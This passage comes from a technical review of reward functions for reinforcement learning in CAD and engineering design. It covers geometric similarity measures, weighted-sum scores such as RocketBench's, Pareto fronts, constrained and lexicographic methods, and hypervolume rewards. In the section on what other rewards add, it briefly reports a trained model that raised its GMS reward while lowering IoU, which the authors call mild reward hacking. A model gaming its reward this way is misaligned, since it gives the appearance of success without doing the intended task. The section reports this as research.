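Chamfer distance (CD), another common measure, averages the distance from points on each surface to the nearest point on the other. It compares surfaces rather than volumes, but its penalty grows with distance, so small errors affect the score as little as they do in IoU. *RA-CAD* (2026) uses $e^{-\gamma\,\mathrm{CD}}$ as part of its reward, and this term has the same weakness.

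Chen and colleagues propose DrawScore, which compares line drawings of the two parts. CAD software projects each part into front, top and right-hand views, as in an engineering drawing, with visible and hidden edges. DrawScore measures what fraction of the line length in each drawing has a matching line in the other. In the front view of the cube, the outline is 400 mm long, and the hole adds 50 mm of hidden lines: two 20 mm sides and a 10 mm bottom. If the hole is missing, 11.1% of the reference's line length has no match. All the plain cube's lines have a match, so the two fractions are 0.889 and 1, and their harmonic mean is 0.94.

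The next table gives the loss for this hole and for a hole half its size. Both calculations count overlapping lines once and use Chen and colleagues' tolerance of 0.5% of the part's diagonal. The Chamfer figures are fractions of the diagonal.

| Measure | Averages over | k | q | Loss, 10 mm hole | Loss, 5 mm hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | Volume | 3 | 0 | 0.157% | 0.020% |
| Chamfer distance | Surface | 2 | 1 | 0.076% | 0.010% |
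| Surface F-score | Surface | 2 | 0 | 0.6% | 0.14% |
| DrawScore | Projected lines | 1 | 0 | 5.9% | 3.0% |

Halving the hole's size cuts its weight to an eighth in IoU but only to about half in DrawScore. Chen and colleagues tested the formula by removing blind holes with radii from 1 to 16 mm. The measured exponents were within 0.2 of k + q for all five measures they compared.

The final score is the lowest of the three view scores. If a design has a square hole where the reference has a round one of the same width, the front and side views look identical and only the top view shows the error, so averaging the scores would dilute it. The choice of lines also matters. Edge Chamfer distance, an older measure, uses only sharp edges. When Chen and colleagues removed a smooth waist from a part, that distance barely changed, whereas DrawScore fell to about 80%.

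DrawScore has weaknesses of its own. Filling in the opening of a wheel changes a large volume but leaves the circles in the drawing almost unchanged. In parts with internal cavities, many hidden lines overlap. The proposed remedy, adding section views, has not yet been evaluated. DrawScore also takes longer to compute than the other measures.

### DrawScore on real outputs and as a reward

Chen and colleagues scored 1,188 valid parts from six configurations of existing CAD agents. Of the 1,007 with an IoU of at least 0.95, 190 (18.9%) scored below 0.95 on DrawScore. Of the 827 with a DrawScore of at least 0.95, only 10 (1.2%) had an IoU below 0.95. Some of this asymmetry arises because DrawScore deducts more than IoU for most small errors, which makes 0.95 a stricter threshold. But the low-scoring parts the researchers inspected did contain local mistakes, so an IoU above 0.95 is poor evidence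 that the details are right.

The case for DrawScore as a reward is weaker. The researchers ran 400 steps of RL from the same starting model with each of several rewards, then tested each resulting model on 153 parts.

| Reward | Valid outputs | IoU | Surface F-score | DrawScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 75.2% | 0.338 | 0.307 | 0.242 |
| DrawScore | 89.5% | 0.445 | 0.369 | 0.272 |
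| IoU | 93.5% | 0.484 | 0.407 | 0.263 |

The DrawScore reward improved every measure, but the IoU reward produced more valid parts and better overall shapes, and nearly matched it on DrawScore. This is probably because the model still got the basic shape wrong. Its average IoU was only 0.338, so correcting the body of the part would improve its results more than adding holes. DrawScore should help more once the volumes are nearly right, as they were for the agents in the first test, but this experiment did not train a model that accurate.

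### What other rewards add

Other researchers keep IoU and add a second signal. *ReCAD* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) also compares rendered images of the two parts and uses the lower of the IoU and the image similarity, so a part must do well on both. Zhai and colleagues compare the generated program's text with the reference program's, looking for matching dimensions, mirrored features and repeated patterns. A program that fails to run can still earn this part of the reward.

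Zhang, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Rethinking Human Intent-to-CAD*, represent each part as a graph of which faces touch, count the edits needed to turn one graph into the other, and compute 1/(1 + edits). The reward is 0.2 times this score plus 0.8 times IoU, and an invalid program gets −0.1. For the cube, the missing hole removes two faces and two contacts, which makes four edits and lowers the reward from 1 to 0.84. With IoU alone, it would drop by less than 0.002. A hole in the wrong place on the same face leaves the graph unchanged.

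| Work | Signal added to IoU | Main change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Image similarity | Mean Chamfer distance (× 1,000) from 73.47 to 29.61 | An earlier method |
| Joglekar and colleagues | None | IoU from 0.370 to 0.560 | Same model before RL |
| Zhai and colleagues | Patterns in the program | IoU from 0.717 to 0.734 | Same model before RL |
| Kabisov and colleagues | None, but a score after each operation | IoU from 75.2% to 88.2% | Same model before RL |
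| Zhang and colleagues | Graph of touching faces | Invalid outputs from about 1% to 0.2–0.4% | Same model before RL |

The rewards can't be ranked from these figures, because the models, inputs and test parts all differ. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the median Chamfer distance fell only from 8.09 to 7.45, so most of the gain came from having fewer very bad parts. Zhang and colleagues tested the RL stage as a whole, so their results don't show how much the face graph contributed.

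Results for IoU alone are also mixed. It worked well for Joglekar, Kabisov and Chen and their colleagues, but when Zhai and colleagues used only IoU and the validity check, the score fell from 0.717 to 0.700. Their model had already learned DeepCAD by imitation, so it had less to gain than a model moving to a new collection. But Kabisov and colleagues' model started with an even higher score on DeepCAD and still improved, so that can't be the whole explanation. The number of samples may matter. Zhai and colleagues drew 4 per image, while Kabisov and colleagues drew 32 per step and discarded the uninformative groups. The differences in the ConCAD experiment are also small enough that repeated runs might change the order.

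A measure that is useful for checking parts can still make a poor reward. Kabisov and colleagues point out that a part can have a high IoU even if its surfaces are the wrong kind. For example, a 32-sided prism inscribed in a cylinder has an IoU of 0.994 with it, but an engineer who wants to change the diameter finds 32 flat faces instead of a curved surface. Their own measure, the Generalized Match Score (GMS), also compares the directions in which surfaces face. Using GMS as the reward raised the average GMS on 1,000 mechanical parts from 0.686 to 0.729 but lowered IoU from 0.803 to 0.759, a mild case of reward hacking. Using IoU as the reward improved both scores.

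### What a reference cannot settle

A close match to the reference doesn't show that a part meets its requirements. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) tested eight models on 300 design tasks each. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed. Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 built a valid solid, but 58.1% of those solids broke at least one engineering or manufacturing requirement. The manufacturing checks were basic: walls at least 1 mm thick, holes at least 2 mm wide, and no hole deeper than eight times its width. A part that passes them can still be expensive, because its cost also depends on the material, the machines and the number of parts ordered.

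A match at one size also doesn't show that the part is easy to edit. In one program that Singh and colleagues examined, the setting for a flange's radius also changed the base of a cone and the circle of bolt holes. Every version could be built and simulated, but at the smallest radius the stress was 3.43 MPa, compared with 1.15 MPa in the reference. *MIRAGE-CAD* (2026) tests for such faults by changing a program's parameters, rebuilding the part and checking whether the shape changes. *A Design-Intent-Preserving Agent Harness for Parametric CAD Modeling* (2026) increases the extrusion depth and compares the result with a reference edited the same way. Either test could become part of a reward, but it would require at least one more build per candidate.

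*neuralCAD-Edit* (2026) supplements the geometric measures with ratings from five CAD experts for its editing tasks, because the reference edit may not be the only correct one. For the same reason, a reward for matching a reference limits what RL can discover. IoU is highest when the part is an exact copy of the reference, so a bracket that carries the same load with 20% of the material cut away scores 0.8.

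## Combining several criteria into one score

A bracket that uses 20% less material is an improvement only if the saving matters more than whatever got worse as a result, such as stiffness or price. An evaluator that measures performance usually produces several numbers, but most RL algorithms need a single reward. The common solution is a *weighted sum*, which multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results.

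RocketBench, a set of rocket design tasks, scores designs with a weighted sum in which every term is written out. *LLMs for Engineering* (Simonds, 2025) connected language models to RocketPy, a flight simulator whose predicted peak altitudes have come within 2% of those measured in documented test flights. Simonds added a stress calculation and a price for each motor and material. The model chooses one of seven commercial motors, the dimensions and materials of the body, nose cone, fins and tail, the parachutes, the payload, and the angle and direction of launch. Simple checks reject impossible rockets, such as one with a motor wider than its body.

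### What the rocket score implies

In the altitude task, the rocket should climb to 3,048 metres (10,000 feet), as in one category of the Spaceport America Cup, a student competition. The score is

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{altitude}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{structure}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{drift}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{cost}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{landing}}$$

Each part runs from 0 to 1. The structure part is 1 if the rocket survives the flight and 0 if it breaks. The others fall in a straight line from 1 to 0 and then stay at 0. The last column of the table gives the change that lowers a rocket's total score by 0.1. For example, each dollar up to $1,000 lowers the total by 0.15/1,000, so an additional $667 within that range lowers it by 0.1.

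| Criterion | Weight | Part reaches zero at | Change that costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak altitude | 0.5 | 100% error | Missing by 610 m (20%) |
| Structure | 0.1 | Any failure | One failure |
| Sideways drift | 0.1 | 914 m | 914 m |
| Cost | 0.15 | $1,000 | $667 |
| Landing speed | 0.15 | 25 m/s | 16.7 m/s |

A structural failure therefore lowers the score as much as $667 of spending or a 20% altitude error. If two rockets fly the same path, a $200 rocket that breaks scores 0.005 more than a $900 rocket that survives. Few teams would prefer the rocket that breaks, but this ranking follows from five weights that each look reasonable. Simonds chose the weights by judgement to approximate competition scoring.

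A $1,000 rocket gets no points for cost, so spending more doesn't lower its score. Two of the seven motors cost more than that on their own, at $1,100 and $1,250. With either of them, a carbon-fibre body scores no worse than a plywood one that flies equally well. The sample design in the prompt uses the $1,100 motor. The prompt also defines a safe landing as one below 5 m/s, but the formula gives no bonus for reaching that speed. Slowing from 6 to 5 m/s earns 0.006, the same as slowing from 16 to 15 m/s.

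What a policy learns depends on how much each criterion varies between designs as well as on its weight, because GRPO compares designs within a group. If every sampled rocket survives, the structure term has no effect on the update. If the unweighted altitude scores differ by 0.4 and the cost scores by 0.02, altitude shifts the total 67 times as much as cost does, although its weight is only 3.3 times as large.

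Simonds's other task is to land near a point 5.65 km away. In the text, landing accuracy makes up 75% of the score, structure 15%, and cost and landing speed 5% each. The printed formula instead has a weight of 0.05 for structure, so its weights sum to 0.90. That formula cannot produce the scores of 91.6 and 95.6 out of 100 that Simonds reports, so the program probably used the 15%. A structural failure lowers the score as much as landing 1,131 m off target if the weight is 0.15, or 377 m off if it is 0.05.

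### Results on RocketBench

Simonds used GRPO to train Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, and compared it with larger models that were not trained on the task. The human baseline was ten attempts by one person with several years of experience in university rocketry competitions.

| Designer | Altitude task | Landing task |
|---|---|---|
| Best untrained model, average of ten designs | 62.14 (Claude 3.7) | 31.21 (o1) |
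| Best untrained model, revising after feedback | 75.73 (Claude 3.7) | 71.78 (o1) |
| Human, best attempt | 76.57 | 91.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B after RL, best design | 79.98 | 95.6 |

The untrained models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are now less informative than the gain from training. The small model's average score rose from 0.19 to 0.76 over 50 training steps on the altitude task, and from 0.02 to about 0.94 over 84 steps on the landing task. Simonds estimates that the model needed about 3,000 simulations to pass the human score. The human had ten attempts, so the comparison doesn't show that the model designs better per attempt, and one person's score is weak evidence of human ability in general.

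It is also hard to tell from the totals what the rockets were like. The trained model's lead of 3.4 points on the altitude task could mean that its rocket was $227 cheaper or peaked 208 m closer to the target. On the landing task, the model's best reported landing was 12 m from the target. If that rocket also had the top score, and the stated weights applied, it lost almost nothing on accuracy but lost 0.042 of the 0.10 available for cost and landing speed. A $650 rocket that lands at 5 m/s and a $250 rocket that lands at 15 m/s would each lose that much. Simonds includes a picture of the best landing design but does not describe any odd ones.

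### A compromise that no weights can select

Different weights would fix some of these trades, but no choice of weights can select certain designs. Suppose a program has found three brackets and scored each from 0 to 1 on lightness and stiffness. Bracket A scores (1, 0), so it is very light but bends easily. Bracket B scores (0, 1), and bracket C is a compromise at (0.4, 0.4).

A design *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. None of these brackets dominates another, so all three are on the *Pareto front*, the set of designs that no other design dominates. An engineer could reasonably want C, since it is the only one that is neither heavy nor flimsy.

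Suppose design A scores 1 for lightness and 0 for stiffness, design B scores 0 for lightness and 1 for stiffness, and design C scores 0.4 for both. If lightness has weight w and stiffness has weight 1 − w, A's total is w, B's is 1 − w, and C's is 0.4 for any w. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so A or B always beats C.

A graph with lightness on one axis and stiffness on the other shows why. Designs with equal weighted scores lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. As this line moves outwards, the last design it touches is the winner. The line from A to B passes through (0.5, 0.5), and C lies below it, so the moving line always passes C before it has passed both A and B. If C had scored (0.6, 0.6), it would lie beyond the line from A to B and win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

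*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) uses the term *convex hull* for the set of designs that some weighting of the criteria can select. Its example is a mining company with three possible sites. Two each yield a different mineral, and the third yields some of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it serves clients with different interests, but if its yields are too low, no pair of mineral prices, used as weights, can select it.

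If the company could alternate between the specialist sites, it might get more of both minerals than the mixed site provides. Roijers and colleagues show that the convex hull is enough whenever such mixtures are acceptable. They usually aren't acceptable for a single product. Choosing A and B half the time each gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), but the bracket on the shelf is still either flimsy or heavy.

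As an engineer lowers w past 0.5, the result jumps from A to B with nothing in between. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the same for a problem with a continuous range of solutions: minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below a limit. If the objective is cos x + c sin x, no value of c gives the right answer, because any c below 1 gives the solution that ignores the limit and any c above 1 gives sin x = 0, which is far stricter than necessary. They also point out that checking for this problem in advance requires knowing the shape of the trade-off curve, which means solving the original problem first.

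### Units and normalisation

Changing the units of a criterion has the same effect as changing its weight. If Simonds had divided the rocket's cost by $2,000 instead of $1,000 and kept the weight at 0.15, a structural failure would be worth $1,333 instead of $667. Saying that cost "counts for 15%" is therefore meaningless without giving the scale.

Rescaling can also happen unnoticed, because some programs divide each criterion by the range seen so far. If the most expensive rocket so far costs $1,000 and the policy then proposes one for $5,000, each dollar counts for a fifth as much, and the ranking of designs may change even though nobody has changed a weight. Using a fixed scale for each criterion prevents this.

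Rescaling by a constant cannot make bracket C win, because stretching a graph keeps straight lines straight, but a curved transformation can. Taking square roots leaves A and B where they are but moves C to (0.63, 0.63), so C wins for any w between 0.37 and 0.63. The square root makes a gain in stiffness count for more when stiffness is low than when it is high, and engineers often value stiffness this way.

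### Setting requirements as constraints

The following table shows which bracket wins under several alternatives to a weighted sum.

| Method | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Any weights | A or B |
| Constraint on average stiffness | At least 0.4 | A 60% of the time, B 40% |
| Constraint on every bracket's stiffness | At least 0.4 | C |
| Lightness first, then stiffness | Tolerance below 0.6 | A |
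| Lightness first, then stiffness | Tolerance from 0.6 to just under 1 | C |
| Chebyshev distance | Weight on lightness between 0.375 and 0.625 | C |
| Product of the scores | None | C |

A constraint suits a requirement that no other gain can offset, such as surviving the flight. Ramirez and colleagues argue that engineers should state such a requirement as a limit, because a limit has recognisable units and anyone can check whether the result meets it. A penalty weight has neither advantage, and lowering it relaxes the requirement in a way that can look like routine tuning. Finding the right weight can also take many training runs. In one of their examples, a neural network had to drop at least half of its parameters, and a systematic search for the right penalty took seven full training runs, while a constrained method needed one.

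The simplest way to enforce constraints is to give a score of zero to every design that breaks one, but then the program may have nothing to learn from. In one actuator problem, only 0.22% of random designs meet all the constraints, so about 98% of groups of eight random designs would contain no acceptable design.

*Lagrange multipliers* give a more gradual signal. The program adds a penalty for missing the limit and adjusts the penalty's weight λ during training. For the brackets, with a minimum stiffness of 0.4, the training score is

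$$\text{lightness} + \lambda\,(\text{stiffness} - 0.4)$$

After each update, λ rises if the average stiffness is below 0.4 and falls if it is above, but never below zero. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes this method for RL in general and notes that, with unlimited data, the method converges to the best policy that meets the constraints.

That guarantee concerns averages, which can be a serious problem in design. If λ starts at 0 with a step size of 0.1, the policy settles on A, whose stiffness falls short by 0.4, so λ rises by 0.04 per update. After 25 updates, λ reaches 1 and A and B tie at 0.6, while C still scores 0.4. Once λ passes 1, B scores highest, the average stiffness exceeds the limit, and λ falls again. The policy may keep switching between A and B, or it may settle on choosing A 60% of the time and B 40%. That mixture beats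 C on average, with a stiffness of exactly 0.4 and a lightness of 0.6, but 60% of the brackets have no stiffness at all.

The remedy is to penalise each bracket's own shortfall and give no credit for exceeding the limit. A then scores 1 − 0.4λ, B scores 0 and C scores 0.4, so C scores highest once λ exceeds 1.5. Extra stiffness in one bracket can no longer offset a shortfall in another. *Autonomous Adaptive Solver Selection for Chemistry Integration via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a penalty of this kind to reduce the computation needed for chemical simulations, counting only the part of each error above the tolerance as a violation.

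*Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) reports that results depend on the multipliers' starting values and that the multipliers can oscillate, which makes training unstable. Ramirez and colleagues recovered the right answer to their cosine problem only with a well-damped update rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may violate its constraints while the multiplier is still adapting. Violations by a factory robot are dangerous, but in a simulated design task they only waste simulations, provided that someone checks the finished design against every limit.

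### Ordered priorities

Sometimes an engineer knows which criterion matters most but not what level of it is achievable. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse, Hammond and colleagues train a policy to maximise the most important reward, then to maximise the next one without giving up any of the first, and so on. Dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. A rocket designer might put survival first, altitude next and cost last.

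Strict ordering makes the lower priorities almost irrelevant when the top one is a continuous quantity. Two rockets rarely reach exactly the same altitude, so a rocket that comes one centimetre closer to the target would beat one that costs half as much. With a tolerance of 30 m, altitudes that close count as equal, and cost decides between them. But choosing the tolerance is itself a trade-off, and a small change in it can change the winner. With lightness first, bracket A wins at any tolerance below 0.6. At 0.6, C counts as equal to A in lightness and wins on stiffness. At 1, B also counts as equal and beats both on stiffness.

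Skalse and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge to a policy that follows the order of priorities, under conditions that include a sufficiently small tolerance. The proofs do not guarantee safety during learning. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, found practical faults in existing methods for a variant with thresholds, including policies that never reached the goal. If a task scores only finished designs, an engineer can avoid most of this complexity by ranking the designs in each batch according to the priorities and turning the ranks into rewards.

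### Nonlinear scores

A nonlinear formula can select C while still producing a single number. The *Chebyshev* score starts from an ideal point p, which may be unattainable, and penalises the criterion that falls furthest short of it. Roijers and colleagues give it as

$$-\max_i\, w_i\,|p_i - V_i| \;-\; \epsilon \sum_i w_i\,|p_i - V_i|$$

where $V_i$ is the design's value on criterion i. The small second term breaks ties, so that an improvement on any criterion always raises the score. Take (1, 1) as the ideal, equal weights and ε = 0.01. Brackets A and B each miss the ideal by 1 on one criterion and score −0.505. C misses by 0.6 on both and scores −0.306, so it wins. Every design on the Pareto front wins for some choice of Chebyshev weights, which is not true of a weighted sum.

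A drawback of the Chebyshev score is that the scores for individual steps don't add up to the score for the total. Suppose the ideal is (3, 3), and a program earns (0, 3) in one step and (3, 0) in the next. The total is exactly (3, 3), which scores 0, but scoring each step separately and adding the results gives −3.03. Many RL algorithms rely on rewards that add up, so they would learn the wrong thing from step-by-step Chebyshev scores. This doesn't matter in RocketBench or in other tasks where the program receives one score for a complete design. A program that builds a design in stages must receive its reward at the end.

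Multiplying the scores is simpler. A and B get 0, and C gets 0.16. If RocketBench multiplied its total by the structure score, no broken rocket could beat an intact one. Changing a unit also doesn't change how the designs rank, because it multiplies every design's score by the same factor. Multiplying still implies a trade-off, because a 10% improvement in one criterion raises the product as much as a 10% improvement in any other. The choice of zero also matters, because a design that scores zero on one criterion gets no credit for the rest. Early in training, most designs may therefore look equally bad.

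### Returning several designs instead of one

All these methods require someone to decide on trade-offs before seeing what is possible. Roijers and colleagues point out that people find it easier to choose between real alternatives than to weigh hypothetical ones. In their example, a train line would speed up a city's transport but spoil a view. A planner may struggle to put a number on the view but easily choose between two finished plans. This practical difficulty remains even if the reward hypothesis is correct and a single number could, in principle, express every goal. *Multi-objective RL* therefore keeps the criteria separate and returns a set of policies or designs to choose from.

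The most direct approach is to train one policy for each set of weights. With three criteria and weights in steps of 0.1, that takes 66 training runs. In *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Friedman and Fontaine (2018) instead trained a single policy that takes the weights as an input. After each step, their program recalculated the reward for several other sets of weights and learned from those as well. They tested it on a simulated particle that had to reach a target quickly or with little fuel. The trained policy shifted from one priority to the other as the weights changed, and it nearly matched the best possible behaviour. Because the method uses weighted sums, no set of weights makes C the best choice.

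*Hypervolume* is a measure for comparing sets of designs. It is the area, or the volume with three criteria, that a set dominates, measured from a fixed reference point worse than all the designs. With two criteria, each design covers a rectangle between itself and the reference point, and overlapping parts count once. With the reference point at (−0.1, −0.1), brackets A and B together cover 0.21. Adding C raises this to 0.37, so the set scores higher for including the compromise that weighted sums miss.

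The hypervolume depends on the reference point. With the reference point at (0, 0), the rectangles for A and B have no area, and C accounts for the entire hypervolume of 0.16. A high hypervolume can come from a few good designs with large gaps between them. *MOCHA* (2026) therefore also measures *spacing*, the standard deviation of the distance from each design to its nearest neighbour. Low spacing means the designs are evenly spread.

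### MORL-DB and a car suspension

*Multi-Objective Optimal Design Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by De Santanna, Guidotti and colleagues at Politecnico di Milano, presents a method called MORL-DB that avoids weights. MORL-DB gives a design a reward of 1 if no earlier design dominates it and 0 otherwise. A design that breaks v out of n constraints gets −1/(1 + n − v). With six constraints, breaking one gives a reward of −0.17 and breaking all six gives −1. This guides the policy towards acceptable designs, but the penalty depends only on the number of violations, so exceeding a stress limit by 1% is penalised as much as exceeding it threefold.

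The method was tested on a car suspension with two variables, the stiffness of the spring and the strength of the damper, and on two standard test problems. The three goals for the suspension were a steady load on the tyre, little suspension travel and a comfortable ride. The method was compared with NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm, and parameter space investigation (PSI), which spreads designs evenly over the whole range.

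| Problem | | MORL-DB | PSI | NSGA-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car suspension | Designs evaluated | 1,000 | 2,300 | 6,000 |
| | Pareto designs found | 638 | 598 | 600 |
| | Time | 179 s | 0.02 s | 0.12 s |
| Viennet (2 variables) | Designs evaluated | 4,000 | 600,000 | 25,000,000 |
| | Pareto designs found | 533 | 520 | 520 |
| | Time | 30.5 min | 23.8 min | 12.6 min |
| Osyczka–Kundu (6 variables, 6 constraints) | Designs evaluated | 25,000 | 100,000,000 | 22,100 |
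| | Pareto designs found | 32 | 44 | 100 |
| | Time | 72 min | 79 min | 9 s |

On the suspension, MORL-DB needed a sixth as many evaluations as NSGA-II but took about 1,500 times as long, because training the networks took far more time than evaluating the formulas. MORL-DB used 5,000 fewer evaluations and took 179 seconds longer, so it would finish first if each evaluation took more than about 0.04 seconds. Most engineering simulations take much longer than that.

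However, this calculation leaves out tuning. De Santanna and colleagues needed many trials to find good settings for MORL-DB, and on the two test problems changing a single setting could make training fail. The suspension problem was also easy. About a quarter of PSI's evenly spread designs were already on the problem's Pareto front, so a method could find hundreds of Pareto designs without learning much. NSGA-II spread its designs far more evenly than MORL-DB on this problem, with a spacing of 0.018 against 0.352. On the hardest problem, with six variables and six constraints, NSGA-II found three times as many Pareto designs with fewer evaluations.

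The reward lets a policy keep earning 1 by repeating a Pareto design, because nothing dominates an exact copy of one. The noise that MORL-DB adds to each design works against this, but the noise fades during training.

### Rewarding a circuit for what it adds

Rewarding each design for the hypervolume it adds closes that gap, since a copy adds nothing. Takeshita, Uebayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, did this at Hitachi with language models that write circuit code. The model receives a specification and a list of the circuits it has already written, with the estimated power, delay and area of each, and writes another. A circuit scores 0 if it fails its functional tests and 1 plus its added hypervolume if it passes, with the total capped to keep training stable.

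The three criteria are ratios to a reference circuit, so (1, 1, 1) matches the reference and higher is better. A circuit earns 1 for passing the tests, plus any volume that earlier circuits didn't cover. Suppose the model's first circuit matches the reference. It covers a volume of 1, so it earns 2. The next circuit uses half the power but has twice the delay, which puts it at (2, 0.5, 1). Its volume is also 1, but the first circuit already covers half of that, so it earns 1.5. A repeat of either circuit earns only 1.

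Takeshita and colleagues tested this on 45 circuit problems with two starting models. For each problem, they pooled the best circuits from every method and measured what share of the pool's hypervolume each method reached after ten attempts.

| Training | VeriReason-3B | CodeV-R1-Distil-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None for power, delay or area | 19.1% | 38.4% |
| Single score, one circuit at a time | 18.0% | 37.8% |
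| Single score, with the list of earlier circuits | 21.6% | 32.0% |
| Added hypervolume, with the list | 32.4% | 43.2% |

The single score multiplies the three ratios. The last two rows give the fairest comparison because they differ only in the reward, and there training with added hypervolume scores about 11 points higher for both models. With the single score, the model often wrote the same circuit again, since that reward is just as high when a good circuit is repeated. Training with the single score but without the list left both models slightly worse than no such training. That result partly reflects the measure, which favors a varied set of circuits, and an engineer who wants only the circuit with the best product of the three ratios doesn't need a varied set.

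The researchers trained the list-based versions on only 78 problems, all chosen because area and delay conflict in them. The power, delay and area figures are only estimates from tools. A hypervolume reward takes longer to compute as the number of criteria grows.

### Steering towards a chosen trade-off

Covering the whole Pareto front wastes simulations if the engineer cares about only part of it. *MOON-RL* (Artomov, Massoudi and Schiffmann, 2026) lets the user set a target, such as a price and a safety factor, which need not be achievable. The reward is the progress from the starting design towards the target, multiplied by $e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the perpendicular distance from the straight line between them. A separate penalty applies when a design breaks a constraint. The program trains a new policy for each task and discards it afterwards.

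Artomov and colleagues divide each criterion by a constant estimated from 100 random acceptable designs. They intend this only to make the numbers comparable, but the constants also affect how quickly the reward falls as a design moves sideways. A design that is one rescaled unit off keeps 37% of its reward, and one that is two units off keeps 2%, so halving the constants would narrow the search considerably.

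One test of MOON-RL used actuators combining an electric motor and a gearbox, with 27 design variables. Each method had 30 runs of 300,000 evaluations. When the goals were cost and safety factor, MOON-RL reached 75% of the best known hypervolume near the chosen path in all 30 runs, compared with 13 runs for NSGA-II and 27 for LCMEA, a recent evolutionary method. MOON-RL needed a median of 16,440 evaluations, against 30,800 for LCMEA, but LCMEA ended with a slightly higher hypervolume (54.6 against 52.0).

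MOON-RL did not keep this advantage on the other problems. With cost and torque as the goals, NSGA-II finished slightly ahead. With all three goals, a version of NSGA-II that also aims at a target reached the 75% mark in 4,600 evaluations, while MOON-RL took 8,400. On an artificial problem with a front that is hard to approach, six of MOON-RL's 30 runs never got halfway.

Artomov and colleagues also replaced the RL algorithm with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy, and kept the target, the reward and the restarts. CMA-ES did as well as RL or slightly better on the actuators, but RL did clearly better on the artificial problem. Much of the benefit on the actuators therefore seems to come from how the method encodes the engineer's preference and chooses where to restart, and an engineer could use both with a different optimiser.

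## Whether every design goal can be expressed as one number

Some of the methods above combine several criteria into one number, and others keep them separate. Since 2004, when the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, researchers have disputed whether one number is always enough. As Taha reports in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, the hypothesis holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of as" maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call this one of three dogmas that have shaped the field.

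*Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, made the bolder claim that maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence. In one of its examples, a program earns a point for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might have to learn to recognise pebbles, understand tides, use tools and persuade people to help. Silver and colleagues also wrote that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk.

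In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that a single number cannot represent every set of objectives. Weighted sums cannot select some compromises, and no number can represent certain strict orders of priority. They also argued from biology that an animal has to deal with hunger, thirst and pain, whose relative importance changes with its condition.

The points about weighted sums and biology are weaker than they seem. A weighted sum is only one way to combine scores into a single number, and multiplying the scores can select a compromise that no weighted sum would. A reward can also depend on the animal's condition, so that water earns more when the animal is thirsty. The point about strict priorities is stronger, and it matters in engineering because safety often comes first.

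### Three claims in one

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that a number exists which ranks the outcomes correctly, that a designer can write it down in advance, and that a program can learn from it.

Any ranking of a finite list of finished designs can be expressed as scores. If an engineer ranks 100 brackets, the best can score 100 and the worst 1. But nobody could have assigned those scores before seeing the brackets. A formula can also rank designs wrongly. The rocket score, for example, put a cheap rocket that breaks above a more expensive one that survives. Scoring the best bracket 1 and all the others 0 identifies the right winner but gives a program almost nothing to learn from.

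Vamplew and colleagues object to using a single reward on practical grounds. Even if one would produce the right behaviour, they argue, a designer may find it easier to specify several rewards than to combine them into one. Separate rewards also make it easier to change priorities later and to explain the trade-offs a program made.

### What preferences have to be like

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles on those histories. Gambles matter because RL maximises an average over possible histories. They prove that a single reward can express the preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

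| Axiom | Requirement | An engineer who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, the engineer prefers one or is indifferent | Refuses to compare a quiet pump with one that is easy to repair |
| Transitivity | Preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C | Prefers pump A to B for its noise, B to C for its price, and C to A for its size |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves the preference unchanged | Prefers an aluminium housing to a plastic one, but reverses this if either plan has a 50% chance of ending in steel |
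| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Accepts no risk of collapse, however small, for any saving |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step | Wants the backup pump on whichever electrical circuit the main pump doesn't use |

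The first four axioms guarantee a *utility*, a number whose average ranks every gamble correctly. However, that number may depend on the entire history. The fifth axiom allows the program to split it into rewards for individual steps:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here t is the first step, h is everything that follows, r(t) is the reward for the step, and the discount factor γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. When γ(t) is 1, the step adds the same amount to every future. If a program receives one score for a finished design, it can treat the whole design as a single step, so only the first four axioms matter.

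### When safety comes before cost

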